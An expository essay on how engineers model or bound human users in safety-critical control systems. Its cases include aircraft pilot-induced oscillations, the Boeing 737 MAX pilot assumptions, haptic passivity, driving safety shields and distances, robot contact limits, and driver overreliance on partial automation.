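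The YF-22, a prototype fighter, crashed at Edwards Air Force Base in April 1992. After a low pass over the runway, the pilot selected afterburners and raised the landing gear. Thrust vectoring, which swivels the engine exhaust to turn the aircraft, was still on, so with the gear up the flight control system made the aircraft respond much more strongly to the stick. The designers had not intended vectoring for low, slow flight, and the team had not turned it off as the test procedures required. About 40 feet above the ground, the nose began to swing up and down. After four or five swings, the aircraft hit the runway. The pilot escaped safely.

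He first thought that something had failed, but investigators found no malfunction. The recording shows the tail surfaces swinging to about 20 degrees either side of centre. They can move at most 60 degrees per second, so a full cycle takes at least 1.3 seconds. Each recorded cycle took 1.5 seconds, so the tail surfaces must have been moving about as fast as they could almost the whole time.

Sweden's JAS 39 Gripen fighter crashed twice. The first crash, usually dated to 1989 (the National Research Council's table gives 1990), followed an oscillation on the approach to landing. In the second, at a public display in Stockholm in 1993, the pilot rolled sharply to bring the wings level. His command drove the control surfaces to their limits of travel and speed, and the aircraft rolled further than he expected. He reversed the stick, commanding still more movement from surfaces that were already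 moving as fast as they could. The automatic stabilising loops used the same surfaces, so they stopped working.

Later analysis found that the delay between the stick and the pitching response had grown from less than 100 milliseconds to about 800. Adding 700 milliseconds to the 0.3-second delay in the example would lower the stability limit from 5.2 to 1.6 radians per second. This comparison is only rough, because the crossover model assumes a plant that does not change, and the Gripen ended by pitching up steeply rather than oscillating. The pilot ejected after 5.9 seconds, and nobody was hurt.

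### Making the problem appear in a test

The National Research Council observes that many pilots can fly an aircraft through extensive tests without difficulty before the wrong combination of pilot, aircraft and trigger occurs. Test pilots may be especially likely to miss a fault because they adapt quickly to new aircraft and can compensate for the fault unconsciously. Flight testers usually approach a dangerous condition in small steps, but this precaution can also fail.

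For example, a test team wanted to know whether the US Navy's F-14 fighter could refuel in the air on a backup control system that reduced the top speed of the tail surfaces from 35 to 10 degrees per second. The team expected that rate limiting might cause trouble, so the pilot approached the tanker gradually, checking the handling at each distance. Handling was excellent to within about 5 feet of the basket at the end of the fuel hose. When the refueling probe touched the basket, the aircraft pitched violently. By the time the probe came free, the aircraft was above the tanker's tail and banked at 90 degrees.

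A later test explained why the careful approach had given no warning. The pilot had held position by looking at the tanker's body until the last 2 or 3 feet. He then switched to the basket, where he had to be accurate to inches instead of feet, and his stick movements became three times as large. This change in the user's response changed the demand on the tail surfaces, although the aircraft's control system was the same at 5 feet as at contact.

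Test teams can look for such faults by giving pilots tasks that force them to respond strongly. During development of the Boeing 777, a test aircraft began to pitch up and down just after touchdown. Investigators found they could best reproduce the problem by having the pilot aggressively capture and hold a chosen nose angle while the aircraft was still on the runway. This caused a small oscillation in the normal control mode, but in a simpler backup mode the task was much easier and caused none. Because the task was the same in both modes, the comparison helps show that the control system contributed to the problem. The National Research Council recommended that test pilots search aggressively for such tendencies, in simulators as well as in flight.

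Including a pilot in a test still did not guarantee that it would find the fault. After the YF-22 crash, investigators knew what had happened but could not recreate it with pilots in a simulator. In 1997, according to the National Research Council, engineers had no general criteria for predicting oscillations that involve rate limits or sudden changes in the control system. The crossover model, a mathematical model of the pilot, explains well why delay is dangerous, but it is not enough on its own to certify an aircraft that might change during the manoeuvre.

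### The pilots Boeing assumed

A safety assessment can also fail because it assumes users will respond in a way they do not. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in both investigations. Its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) compared Boeing's assumptions about pilots with preliminary evidence of what the crews had done.

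Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that adjusted the horizontal stabiliser at the tail to push the nose down. It acted in manual flight with the flaps retracted, when a single sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds after they used the switches, so the timing of its next command depended on when they had last used them.

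Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US airliners, Boeing assumed that pilots would readily recognise an unwanted command, counter it with the ordinary controls and immediately trim away any extra force, all without exceptional skill or strength. It also assumed that crews would follow procedures they had memorised. On this basis, it classified unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as a "major" hazard, a less severe category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The classification determined which safety requirements the supporting systems had to meet.

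Boeing put pilots in a simulator to assess the hazard. Engineers moved the simulated stabiliser at the rate and for the time that MCAS would have moved it. The trim wheel turned, the control column became heavier and the nose went down. But the engineers commanded this movement directly and did not simulate the sensor fault that could cause it. The tests also omitted the other warnings that a false sensor reading would have set off, including the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

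Both accident crews had to deal with all of them, starting around takeoff. On the Lion Air flight in Indonesia, MCAS later pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command, but the last few only partly. On the Ethiopian flight, the crew cut off electric power to the stabiliser, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the flight recorder registered two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the power was back on. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

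A different Lion Air crew had faced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. The captain cut off the power, restored it, and cut it off again when the problem returned. He then flew to the destination using manual trim. According to the NTSB, the three crews each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed.

Boeing had in effect replaced the user with a rule that the pilot corrects an unwanted stabiliser movement at once. This rule fails the test of admissible abstraction, because the aircraft passed its assessment with the assumed pilot but was not safe with two of the three real crews. Testing with pilots in the simulator did not expose the mistake, because the simulation left out many of the signals that affect how a pilot understands a fault.

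The NTSB did not show how much of the crews' difficulty came from the competing alerts. Its report describes no experiment that separated the effect of the alerts from that of training, experience or the repeated nose-down commands. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said at its release that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. The evidence more strongly supports the narrower claim that Boeing never tested its assumptions under the conditions a sensor fault would create.

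None of the controllers in these accidents was a neural network. MCAS followed a short rule based on a sensor threshold and a timer. Thill and Riveiro considered traditional ways of evaluating a system with users good enough for classical machines, but the 737 MAX shows that they are not always good enough. A fair criticism of Boeing is that it applied these methods badly, since FAA rules already required alerts to be intelligible when several occurred together. But the FAA had accepted Boeing's assessment, and FAA guidance allowed the assumptions about pilots.

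The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the agency to require Boeing to reconsider its 737 MAX assessments, taking into account every alert that might accompany a fault. Boeing would also have to change the design, procedures or training where pilots might not respond as assumed. The NTSB recommended the same for other US-certified airliners and asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators. It also called for diagnostic tools to show pilots which action to take first.

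Two of the NTSB's recommendations concerned the evaluation method itself. The FAA and industry had reported in a joint 2002 study that no method existed for estimating the probability of human error with a particular design. The NTSB thought that better methods had probably become available since then, but that certification still did not require them. It asked the FAA to develop tools for checking assumptions about how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then to require their use in certification. Under this proposal, a manufacturer could still assume a particular response rather than build a complete dynamic model of the pilot, but would need evidence that pilots respond that way when the failure occurs with all its alerts.

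## When can a bound or a worst case stand in for the user?

Engineers have good reason to avoid user models, because a proof that relies on a wrong model doesn't show that a machine is safe for real people. A worst-case guarantee avoids this problem. Suppose an engineer proves that a machine stays in its safe set for every sequence of user actions in some set U. The proof covers any user whose sequence of actions is in U, whether that user is tired, panicking or has learned to exploit the machine. The user's reasons don't matter, nor does whether they are responding to the machine.

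The main alternative is a simulator that contains modelled people. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that such a simulator is as hard to validate as the driving program it tests. Suppose it accurately predicts one program's accident rate. Engineers then change the program, and the new version very rarely makes a strange manoeuvre that confuses human drivers. The simulator's earlier accuracy did not depend on modelling that confusion, so it is no evidence that the simulator will be accurate for the new version. The argument concerns other road users, but it applies equally to models of the person inside the car.

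A bound is an admissible abstraction if no real user goes outside it. To be useful, it must also be narrow enough that some workable machine can stay safe under any behavior it allows. A bound that allows every possible movement of an aircraft's stick covers all pilots, but no aircraft could stay safe under it, because some of those movements would fly even a sound aircraft into the ground.

### Counting energy

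When a hand grips a machine's handle, power flows between them at a rate equal to force times velocity. Let F be the force of the hand on the machine and v the velocity of the handle. The machine is passive if it never gives back more energy than it has received plus the energy E(0) it stored at the start:

∫ F v dt ≥ −E(0), at every moment.

Springs, weights and brakes are passive. A powered motor may not be.

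Now suppose the machine and the arm are both passive, with stored energies E_m and E_h. Whatever power one receives, the other gives up, so

dE_m/dt ≤ F v and dE_h/dt ≤ −F v.

Adding the two shows that the total stored energy can never rise, so the hand and machine cannot feed a growing oscillation the way the pilots and aircraft did. Neville Hogan and Edward Colgate developed this approach to robot contact in the 1980s. According to *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Passivity of Velocity-Sourced Impedance Control* (2019), the approach is appealing because nobody has a complete model of human dynamics, which are nonlinear and change with time and posture, but passivity covers a large range of possible humans. Stability alone is not enough, because two stable systems that are not passive can be unstable together, as *A hybrid model-based evolutionary optimization with passive boundaries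 for physical human-robot interaction* (2022) notes.

Making the machine passive takes some care. A haptic device is a motorised handle that lets its user feel virtual objects. To imitate a springy wall, it should push back with a force Kx, where x is how far the handle has entered the wall and K is the wall's stiffness. A computer reads the position once every T seconds and holds the force constant in between, so on average the force is late by T/2. For slow movements this gives

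K x(t − T/2) ≈ Kx − (KT/2)v.

The last term adds energy, the opposite of friction, so the handle's own damping b must exceed KT/2. Miandashti and Tavakoli (2014) report a stability condition of this form. With a stiffness of 2,000 newtons per metre and a thousand readings a second, b must exceed 1 newton-second per metre, which an engineer can check in a bench test.

Requiring passivity can also restrict a machine more than necessary. A robot may fail a simple test if it adds energy at any moment, even if it has just absorbed plenty. *Admittance Control Parameter Adaptation for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2017) describes an "energy tank" that tracks the energy the robot has dissipated and lets it use some later. The tank needs an upper limit, because a robot with a very large reserve could behave unstably in practice while remaining formally passive.

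### Arms that are not passive

A person pushing a supermarket trolley supplies energy to it, so users are not passive in every sense. Engineers usually handle this by splitting the user's force into a voluntary force, which the user chooses independently of the machine's motion, and the arm's reaction to being moved, which is the only part that has to be passive.

Dyck, Jazayeri and Tavakoli (2013), in *Is the Human Operator in a Teleoperation System Passive?*, measured how a 23-year-old man's arm reacted while he held the handle of a robot. In some trials, he relaxed while the robot shifted his hand by about 5 millimetres in unpredictable directions. In others, he tried to keep his hand still while the robot pushed with a force of 2 or 5 newtons. They estimated the arm's inertia, damping and stiffness from the recordings and tested whether it was passive at up to 10 cycles per second. The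 relaxed arm was passive in all five trials. The rigid arm was passive in three of five trials at 5 newtons and in none of the five at 2 newtons.

While holding still, the man corrected for movements he could feel and could see on a screen. His voluntary force therefore depended on the machine's motion, so the split into an independent force and a passive reaction no longer worked. A single participant cannot show how common this is, but his case shows that the assumption of independence doesn't hold for every task.

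*Stability Analysis of Teleoperation Systems under Strictly Passive and Non-passive Operator* (Jazayeri, Dyck and Tavakoli, 2013), a companion paper by the same group, measured how far an arm departs from passivity. Another man followed a moving target with the handle, and his arm supplied energy in all four trials, as expected of anyone moving a handle. His shortage of passivity, expressed as damping, was about 27, compared with an excess of about 11 when he relaxed. The paper then derived a stability test for users whose shortage stays below some limit a. In the simplest case, where the user holds a machine with damping b, the test requires b to be greater than a. A bound can therefore still replace the user when the arm is not passive, but the machine must have more damping, which makes it feel heavier to move.

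The limit also has to hold for the machine in question. *Passivity-based Semi-autonomous Rotational Motion Navigation for Rigid-body Networks* (2026) fitted models to people controlling a network of moving bodies. One operator's model was passive when a setting of the system was 3.0, but when it was 2.5 the model failed the passivity test at frequencies above about 2 radians per second. As with the crossover model, an apparent property of the user depends partly on the machine, so a designer who changes the setting would have to measure the user again.

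Passivity rules out only one hazard. An exoskeleton that meets the passivity condition cannot supply the energy for a growing oscillation, but its wearer can still fall, because the energy of a fall comes from gravity.

### Treating the person as an adversary

A second method bounds what people do and assumes they may do the worst thing the bound allows. Hu, Nakamura and Fisac (2021), in *SHARP*, use it for a self-driving car that is overtaking a human driver. They count as a failure any state in which the cars are within 5.5 metres of each other lengthwise and 2 metres sideways, or in which the self-driving car has left the road. A computer can find the safe set by working backwards from the failures:

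1. Mark every failure state.
2. Mark every state from which, whatever the machine does next, some action in U leads to a marked state.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing new.

From any unmarked state, the machine has an action that keeps the system in an unmarked state, whatever the person does. Engineers call this reachability analysis. In principle, it requires no information about people beyond the limits on their actions, but the amount of computation grows very quickly with the number of quantities that describe the state.

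A shield then enforces the result while the machine runs. It checks each command from the ordinary controller and substitutes a safe one if some action by the person could follow that command and take the system out of the safe set. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the ordinary controller works, so the controller may be a deep network that nobody can interpret. This weakens the case for treating machines controlled by neural networks as special. The guarantee still depends on accurate sensors, a correct model of the plant and people's actions staying within the assumed bound.

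Barrier methods use an inequality in place of a map of states. Suppose a robot arm is x metres from its user's body and moves at a speed u chosen by the controller, with positive speeds leading away from the body. The user can also push the arm inwards at up to 0.2 metres per second. The gap never closes if it shrinks no faster than 2x metres per second, since it then decays towards zero without reaching it. To ensure this against the hardest push, the controller must choose

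u ≥ 0.2 − 2x.

When the arm is 30 centimetres from the body, the controller may move it closer at up to 0.4 metres per second. Within 10 centimetres, the controller must move the arm away. This rule works for any pattern of pushing within the bound, including one that responds to the arm. But if the user pushes at 0.3 metres per second, which exceeds the bound, and the controller does only what the rule requires, the gap shrinks at 0.1 + 2x metres per second, where x is the gap in metres, and the arm reaches the body.

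### A following distance without driver psychology

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed, applies worst-case reasoning to traffic. In its rule for following another car, the person replaced by a bound is the driver in front, who is another road user. The rule assumes that the front car may brake at up to a_f. The rear car may continue to accelerate at up to a_acc for a response time ρ, after which it brakes at a_r or more. If the cars start at speeds v_r and v_f, the gap must cover the difference between their stopping distances:

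d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)²/(2a_r) − v_f²/(2a_f).

If the result is negative, the required distance is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres per hour. The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it may accelerate at 3 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 10.4 metres while responding and 57.8 metres while braking, and the front car needs 25 metres to stop. The safe distance is therefore about 43 metres.

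The rear car must start responding as soon as the gap falls below the safe distance. If it starts at a safe distance, it never hits the car in front as long as the assumptions hold. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the rule for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars approaching each other. *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that assuming the worst case removes any need to estimate what other road users intend.

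But the result depends heavily on the bound. If the front car can brake at 10 m/s², the safe distance rises to about 48 metres. In the worst case, a car following at 43 metres would hit the front car at about 23 kilometres per hour. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that their proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed. With no limit on its braking, the rear car would have to treat it as stationary and stay 68 metres back, which they say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. They want regulators to choose the values.

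The braking limit is thus a judgement about what other drivers can reasonably be expected to do, and some cars may be physically able to brake harder. RSS therefore guarantees only that a car will not cause an accident under its rules of responsibility. This may be the right standard for assigning blame, but a passenger can still be injured in an accident that another driver causes.

If the system in the rear car relies on its user to supervise and brake, the response time and braking strength in the formula are the user's. A response time of 1.5 seconds raises the safe distance from 43 to 83 metres. A user who has stopped watching the road may take longer to respond.

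### Limits on contact

Safety standards for industrial robots place limits on the machine. ISO (2025) describes the new edition of ISO 10218-2, the main standard for robot installations, as excluding places that the public or non-working adults can enter. The final draft of that edition, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), incorporates most of the requirements from ISO/TS 15066, the 2016 specification for robots that work alongside people. The Robot Report, a trade publication, also describes the published edition as including that material.

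The draft covers three arrangements. In hand-guided control, a worker steers the robot directly. Speed and separation monitoring keeps a minimum distance between the worker and the moving robot. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it weak. The annex on separation distance is normative, so an installation must follow it to comply, while the annex on contact limits is informative, meaning it offers guidance.

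The draft also avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only a complete application, including the workpiece and the task, can be validated as collaborative. The change makes sense for contact hazards, since a slow arm may be harmless when carrying a box of tissues but dangerous when carrying a knife.

Contact limits don't depend on why someone touched the robot. A worker may reach into its path by reflex, by mistake or out of curiosity, and the impact is the same. A simple calculation shows what the limit does depend on. Treat the body as a spring of stiffness k, and let μ be the effective mass of the collision. If all the energy of motion goes into compressing the spring, ½μv² = F²/(2k), and the peak force is

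F = v√(μk).

Suppose a 5-kilogram robot arm hits a 0.6-kilogram hand, with a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and an invented force limit of 200 newtons. If the hand can move away, μ is about 0.54 kilograms and the maximum allowable speed is 1 metre per second. If the hand is flat against a bench, μ is 5 kilograms and the limit falls to 0.33 metres per second. The draft similarly distinguishes transient contact, where the body can recoil, from quasi-static contact, where the robot traps it.

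The speed in this formula is the speed at which the two approach each other, so the engineer also needs a bound on how fast the worker's hand moves. The person's body also matters. ISO covers workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, so the set H in the admissibility test contains only them. A force that a factory worker tolerates may injure a child or a patient with fragile bones, and both may use medical robots.

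### The price of caution

A bound wide enough to cover everyone can leave the machine unable to do its job. Hu and colleagues found that an ordinary planner that doesn't account for the shield triggers it more often than necessary, and each override may mean hard braking or a sudden swerve. Their planner predicts the other driver's actions and chooses routes on which the shield is less likely to step in. The shield still guards against the worst case, so a wrong prediction makes the drive less efficient but doesn't break the safety guarantee, which makes this a sensible way to use an uncertain model of people. In simulations with recorded human trajectories, the planner improved planning performance by at least 16 percent on average, though real drivers might have reacted to its choices.

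Another approach is to assume that people will help prevent an accident. Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, object that a robot car would have to keep a very large distance from a truly hostile driver. They let the human driver do anything in normal conditions, but assume that a driver who can no longer be sure of avoiding a crash will take one of a set of "backup actions", such as slowing by at least a given amount while steering in any direction. They also assume that the driver anticipates the robot's own backup action, such as gradual braking.

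Before each move, the shield checks whether both cars could still stop safely if the robot braked and the driver took any of the backup actions. If not, the robot brakes at once. In simulations, the method prevented accidents with simulated drivers and with real people steering by keyboard, even when the underlying controller ignored the humans. Inala and colleagues call the property "safety modulo fault" because it does not cover drivers who fail to act as assumed. The backup actions are already a small model of how a person responds. Boeing similarly assumed that pilots would promptly correct an unwanted stabiliser movement, but real crews did not always do so.

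Stopping as a precaution can also be dangerous. Inala and colleagues note that stopping on a motorway is riskier than stopping elsewhere, so a car may first need to reach the shoulder. If an exoskeleton freezes mid-stride, the wearer may fall, depending on their posture and balance, so a safe set that describes only the machine leaves out this harm.

### Widening the bound after a surprise

A machine can adjust the bound as it observes people, instead of fixing it in advance. In *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (Nakamura and Bansal, 2022), a deep network predicts another driver's steering and acceleration as a bell-shaped distribution. The car compares the prediction with what the driver does and sets its confidence, β, between some minimum and 1. It divides the variance by β, so low confidence widens the range of expected actions. It then discards the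 least likely actions, computes every position the other car could reach with the rest, and keeps clear of those positions.

For example, suppose the minimum confidence is 0.25, and the car starts by giving equal weight to minimum and full confidence. It then observes an acceleration three standard deviations from the prediction. This is about 15 times as likely under minimum confidence as under full confidence, so Bayes' rule reduces the weight on full confidence from 50 to 6 percent. The combined value of β falls to 0.30. The range that covers 95 percent of expected actions now extends 3.6 standard deviations either side of the prediction, compared with 1.96 at full confidence.

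In one simulated case, a human driver made a U-turn that the network had not predicted. The car with the adjustable bound detected the possible collision 2 seconds earlier than the car without it and stopped in time, while the other car crashed.

The method makes the car less cautious when people behave as predicted, but it replaces a guarantee against every action with one against likely actions. It discards the rarest actions, and the minimum value of β limits how far the range can grow. If the first surprising action causes the crash, there is no time for the car's confidence in its predictions to drop. An engineer could use the same idea for a user who steers or wears the machine, with the same limitation.

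### Doses that depend on the reading

Banerjee and colleagues object to safety certificates that treat a user's inputs as external noise, because the insulin user they describe took an extra dose in response to high glucose. This is a strong objection to certificates that assume independent random inputs, but it doesn't directly refute a worst-case bound.

A fixed bound on dose size still fails in this case, for a different reason. A dose that is right at one glucose level can be an overdose at another. The user's calculation assumes that each unit of insulin lowers glucose by about 20 mg/dL. The bound must permit 9 units, because a user with a reading of 300 may properly take that much. But it then also permits 9 units at the target of 120, where even 3 units would bring glucose down to about 60. Users who follow the guidance would not take 9 units at 120, but the bound requires the evaluation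 to include that case. No controller could pass, because stopping the pump does not remove insulin already in the body.

A bound that depends on the state could do better. The engineer might assume that a user with glucose G takes at most (G − 120)/20 units, and none below 120. This is a rudimentary user model, since it describes how the user's action depends on the state, but it has no memory, learning or motives. The simulated user obeyed this rule and still became hypoglycaemic, because earlier insulin was still working. So the bound would also have to limit how soon a user can take another dose, and the controller would have to hold back enough insulin to allow for that dose.

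Banerjee and colleagues derive such a set of actions from their model of meals and doses by calculating all the doses its rules could produce in response to likely meals, erring on the side of including too many. They then train a neural network to find a controller and a mathematical certificate that the controller is safe for that set. The bound therefore comes from the user model, and the proof again covers the worst case within it.

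Their guarantee holds with a chosen probability p, which they set at 0.95. A smaller p makes the set include more unusual actions, but may make a certificate impossible to find. *Synthesizing Operationally Safe Controllers* (Banerjee, Lamrani and Gupta, 2025) extends the approach to automatic braking in cars.

The new insulin controller reduced the time simulated patients spent below 70 mg/dL and eliminated readings below 54, which had taken up 2.6 percent of the time under the conventional predictive controller. But time above 180 rose from 11.9 to 16 percent, and time in the desired range stayed at about 81 percent. Under a simpler controller, patients spent 4.4 percent of the time below 70, compared with 3 percent under the new one. With so few patients and such wide variation between them, that difference could be chance. The experiment also did not test whether the certificate still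 holds if a patient's habits change.

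## How do users change once they have the machine?

A bound or a user model that fits people during their first hour with a machine may not fit them a month later. To represent this in the coupled equations, add a quantity θ for what the user has learned so far, including skills, habits and expectations about the machine:

dx_h/dt = f_h(x_h, x; θ).

During a short test θ barely changes, but over weeks of use it can change a great deal. A proof that covers a user at one value of θ does not cover the same user at another unless the engineer has allowed for both. How much users change has to be measured, which is easiest when the machine's own rules stay fixed, because any change in the results must then come from the person.

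### Learning to walk with motorised ankles

In *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, Poggensee and Collins (2021) trained 15 healthy young adults who had never used an assistive device. The participants walked on a treadmill with a motorised frame at each ankle for nearly ten hours over six days. On the first day, a fixed torque pattern reduced their energy use by 10 percent on average compared with wearing the frames at zero torque, although some people used more energy. After training, one group saved 31 percent with the same pattern and 39 percent with a pattern tuned to each wearer. Practice accounted for about half of the total benefit and customisation for about a quarter.

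The researchers modelled energy use after t minutes of assisted walking as

η = a + a₀e^(−ωt),

where a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is the excess at the start and ω is the speed of learning. They counted wearers as expert once the curve came within 5 percent of a. This took 109 minutes, which is longer than most exoskeleton studies last. For a rough sense of scale, suppose energy use starts at 90 percent of its zero-torque level and settles at 70 percent. Reaching expertise in 109 minutes then means that the excess halves about every 43 minutes, so a wearer tested after half an hour would have made less than two-fifths of the eventual improvement.

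The type of practice mattered as well as the amount. People who trained only with the fixed pattern took 218 minutes to become expert. A second group trained while an algorithm searched for the torque pattern that suited each person best, so the pattern varied a lot at first and less later. They took 131 minutes. For a third group, the algorithm restarted its search every day. Their energy use levelled off sooner, but they saved only 17.5 percent with the fixed pattern, and some ended up no better than on the first day. The machine was also adapting in the last two groups, which complicates the comparison, but the researchers measured everyone's progress with the same fixed pattern.

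The wearers also changed how much mechanical power the exoskeleton delivered. The fixed pattern set the torque for each moment of a stride, but the power fell as people practised and settled only after about 175 minutes. Power at a joint is torque multiplied by the speed at which the joint turns, so the wearers must have been moving their ankles differently. Measurements taken with novices would therefore have overstated the power delivered to experienced users.

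Tolerance for torque changed even more slowly. Participants at first found the torque in the fixed pattern too high but were more comfortable with it by the end. In the group with the continuing search, the best peak torque was still rising after six days, and the researchers' model predicted that it would take about 32 hours of optimisation to settle. A torque limit based on novices' complaints could therefore be well below what experienced users want, and one chosen with experts could be too high for beginners.

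All of these measure performance. A wearer who saves energy is not necessarily less likely to fall, and one who has learned to let the motor do some of the ankle's work might recover more slowly if it stopped mid-stride. To find out, researchers would have to interrupt the motor's torque for novices and experts and compare how well they kept their balance.

In *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms*, Poggensee and Collins (2024) analysed the participants who had fully adapted to the exoskeleton. They found that, at high levels of assistance, muscles around the joints without motors became more active. They recommend studying this response over long-term use to prevent overuse injuries, many of which would take longer than the experiment's six days to develop.

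### Drivers who saw the obstacle and waited

Partial (Level 2) driving automation steers a car and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when the system cannot cope. The driver's expectations of the system therefore become part of the user's state. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied those expectations on a test track with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on developing automation. The researchers also worked for Volvo Cars.

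Each participant sat at the wheel while the car drove itself behind another vehicle for about 30 minutes, mostly at 70 kilometres per hour. The vehicle in front then swerved around an obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full garbage bag. The participant had about 3 seconds before the car would hit it.

In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a stretch, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only six steered to avoid it, five of them after the car had started to brake by itself.

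The other 76 drivers were better prepared but faced a harder test, because the car did not brake for the obstacle. Sixteen read a manual that stressed their responsibility to supervise. The other 60 received half an hour of training, which explained that the car could not detect objects on the road. All 76 got reminders if they looked away for too long, and 30 of the trained drivers also got reminders to hold the wheel. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road, but 21 of the 76, or 28 percent, still hit the obstacle. Adding the wheel reminders made no clear difference. Nine of the 30 drivers who got them crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who had the same training but only the attention reminders.

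Many of the drivers who crashed said they had trusted the car to act, or had realised too late that it would not. Even a short wait can leave too little time to brake. At 70 kilometres per hour, an obstacle 3 seconds ahead is about 58 metres away. A car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs about 24 metres to stop, so the driver has about 1.8 seconds to start braking. A driver who sees the obstacle at once but waits 2 seconds to see whether the car will respond can no longer stop in time.

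Victor and colleagues conclude that drivers need to understand that they must act, and that looking at the threat is not enough. Video from the second experiment supports this, since all five drivers who hit the bag were looking ahead throughout the last 5 seconds. In the third experiment, however, 38 percent of those who crashed glanced away during that time, compared with 7 percent of those who did not crash, so inattention probably contributed to some of the crashes.

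Drivers who crashed also reported more trust in the car, averaging 6.2 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.8 for the others. But both groups gave their ratings after the car had failed to brake, and the drivers who had avoided a crash by intervening had good reason to rate it lower. Some participants said that hitting the obstacle would probably not have been dangerous in a controlled test, so the crash rate could be lower on a real road.

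The largest gap in the experiments is that no group met the obstacle in the first few minutes, so the results cannot show how much of the crash rate came from adapting to half an hour of smooth automated driving and how much came from beliefs that drivers brought with them. They do show that a large minority of a trained, supervised and mostly attentive group did not respond in time. Boeing's assumption that pilots would promptly correct an unwanted command failed in a similar way.

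### Attention on ordinary roads

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* reports that drivers in a simulator began their first relevant manoeuvre later when the system was driving than when they drove themselves, and had less time left before a collision. When driving manually, most of them acted before a hazard had fully developed.

Evidence from real roads is consistent with this. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reviews research in which drivers used phones and in-car screens more often with partial automation than without it, and looked away from the road for longer. This research has the advantage of observing people in their own routines, but drivers usually choose when to switch a system on, and they may choose quiet roads where they would have looked away more anyway. Comparing driving with and without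 automation also does not show whether attention declines with experience. To find that out, researchers have to follow the same drivers from their first weeks with a system.

The NTSB investigated two crashes in which Ford cars struck stationary vehicles while BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation system, was on. Three people died. In Philadelphia in March 2024, the driver was impaired by alcohol, probably using a phone, and driving about 72 mph in a 45 mph zone, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the automation. The San Antonio crash a week earlier is clearer evidence about driver attention. That driver was sober as far as police could tell and was following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. He had bought the car new, and it had nearly 12,000 miles on it.

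BlueCruise uses a camera to check where drivers are looking, and alerts them if they look away from the road for 5 seconds straight. Any glance at the road lasting at least 0.2 seconds resets the timer. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the screen three times, for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds, and after each look he glanced at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The system classified him as attentive throughout those 5 seconds. It had alerted him 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB calculated that he spent between 14 and 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away.

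In principle, a driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 and repeat this indefinitely, spending 96 percent of the time looking away without an alert. The monitor would have passed a bench test in which a dummy or an actor looked away once and kept looking away. Real drivers tend to look back and forth, and anyone who gets repeated alerts has a reason to look up just often enough to stop them. Nothing in the investigation shows that the San Antonio driver had learned to do this.

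His experience with the car also gave him little chance to learn one of its important limits. Above 65 miles per hour, Ford's cruise control does not slow down for vehicles its sensors have never detected moving. Ford designed it this way to avoid sudden braking for bridges and signs, but the owner's manual does not specifically mention this limit. A driver could use the system for months without meeting a stopped car in the lane at that speed, and each uneventful trip might make the system seem more capable than it is.

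The NTSB attributed the San Antonio crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. The glance data reasonably support this, but an investigation of one crash cannot show how a driver's attention changed over two years or twelve thousand miles. Investigations also cannot show how often overreliance leads to harm, because they start with the cases in which it did.

### Why the crash counts do not settle it

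Crash rates would better show whether drivers become safer or more dangerous with experience, but the US data do not provide them. Since 2021, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving partial automation. By the end of 2025, Tesla had reported 2,439 incidents, about 85 percent of the total, and no other car maker had reported more than 99.

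These numbers partly reflect how companies find out about crashes. Most of Tesla's reports began with data the cars sent automatically. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an internet forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later when the NTSB contacted it. The NTSB concluded that the database probably misses many crashes. In 2017 it had asked NHTSA to make manufacturers report how many miles their customers drive with automation switched on, but NHTSA did not. Without those mileage figures, nobody can turn the counts into rates, let alone separate new users from experienced ones.

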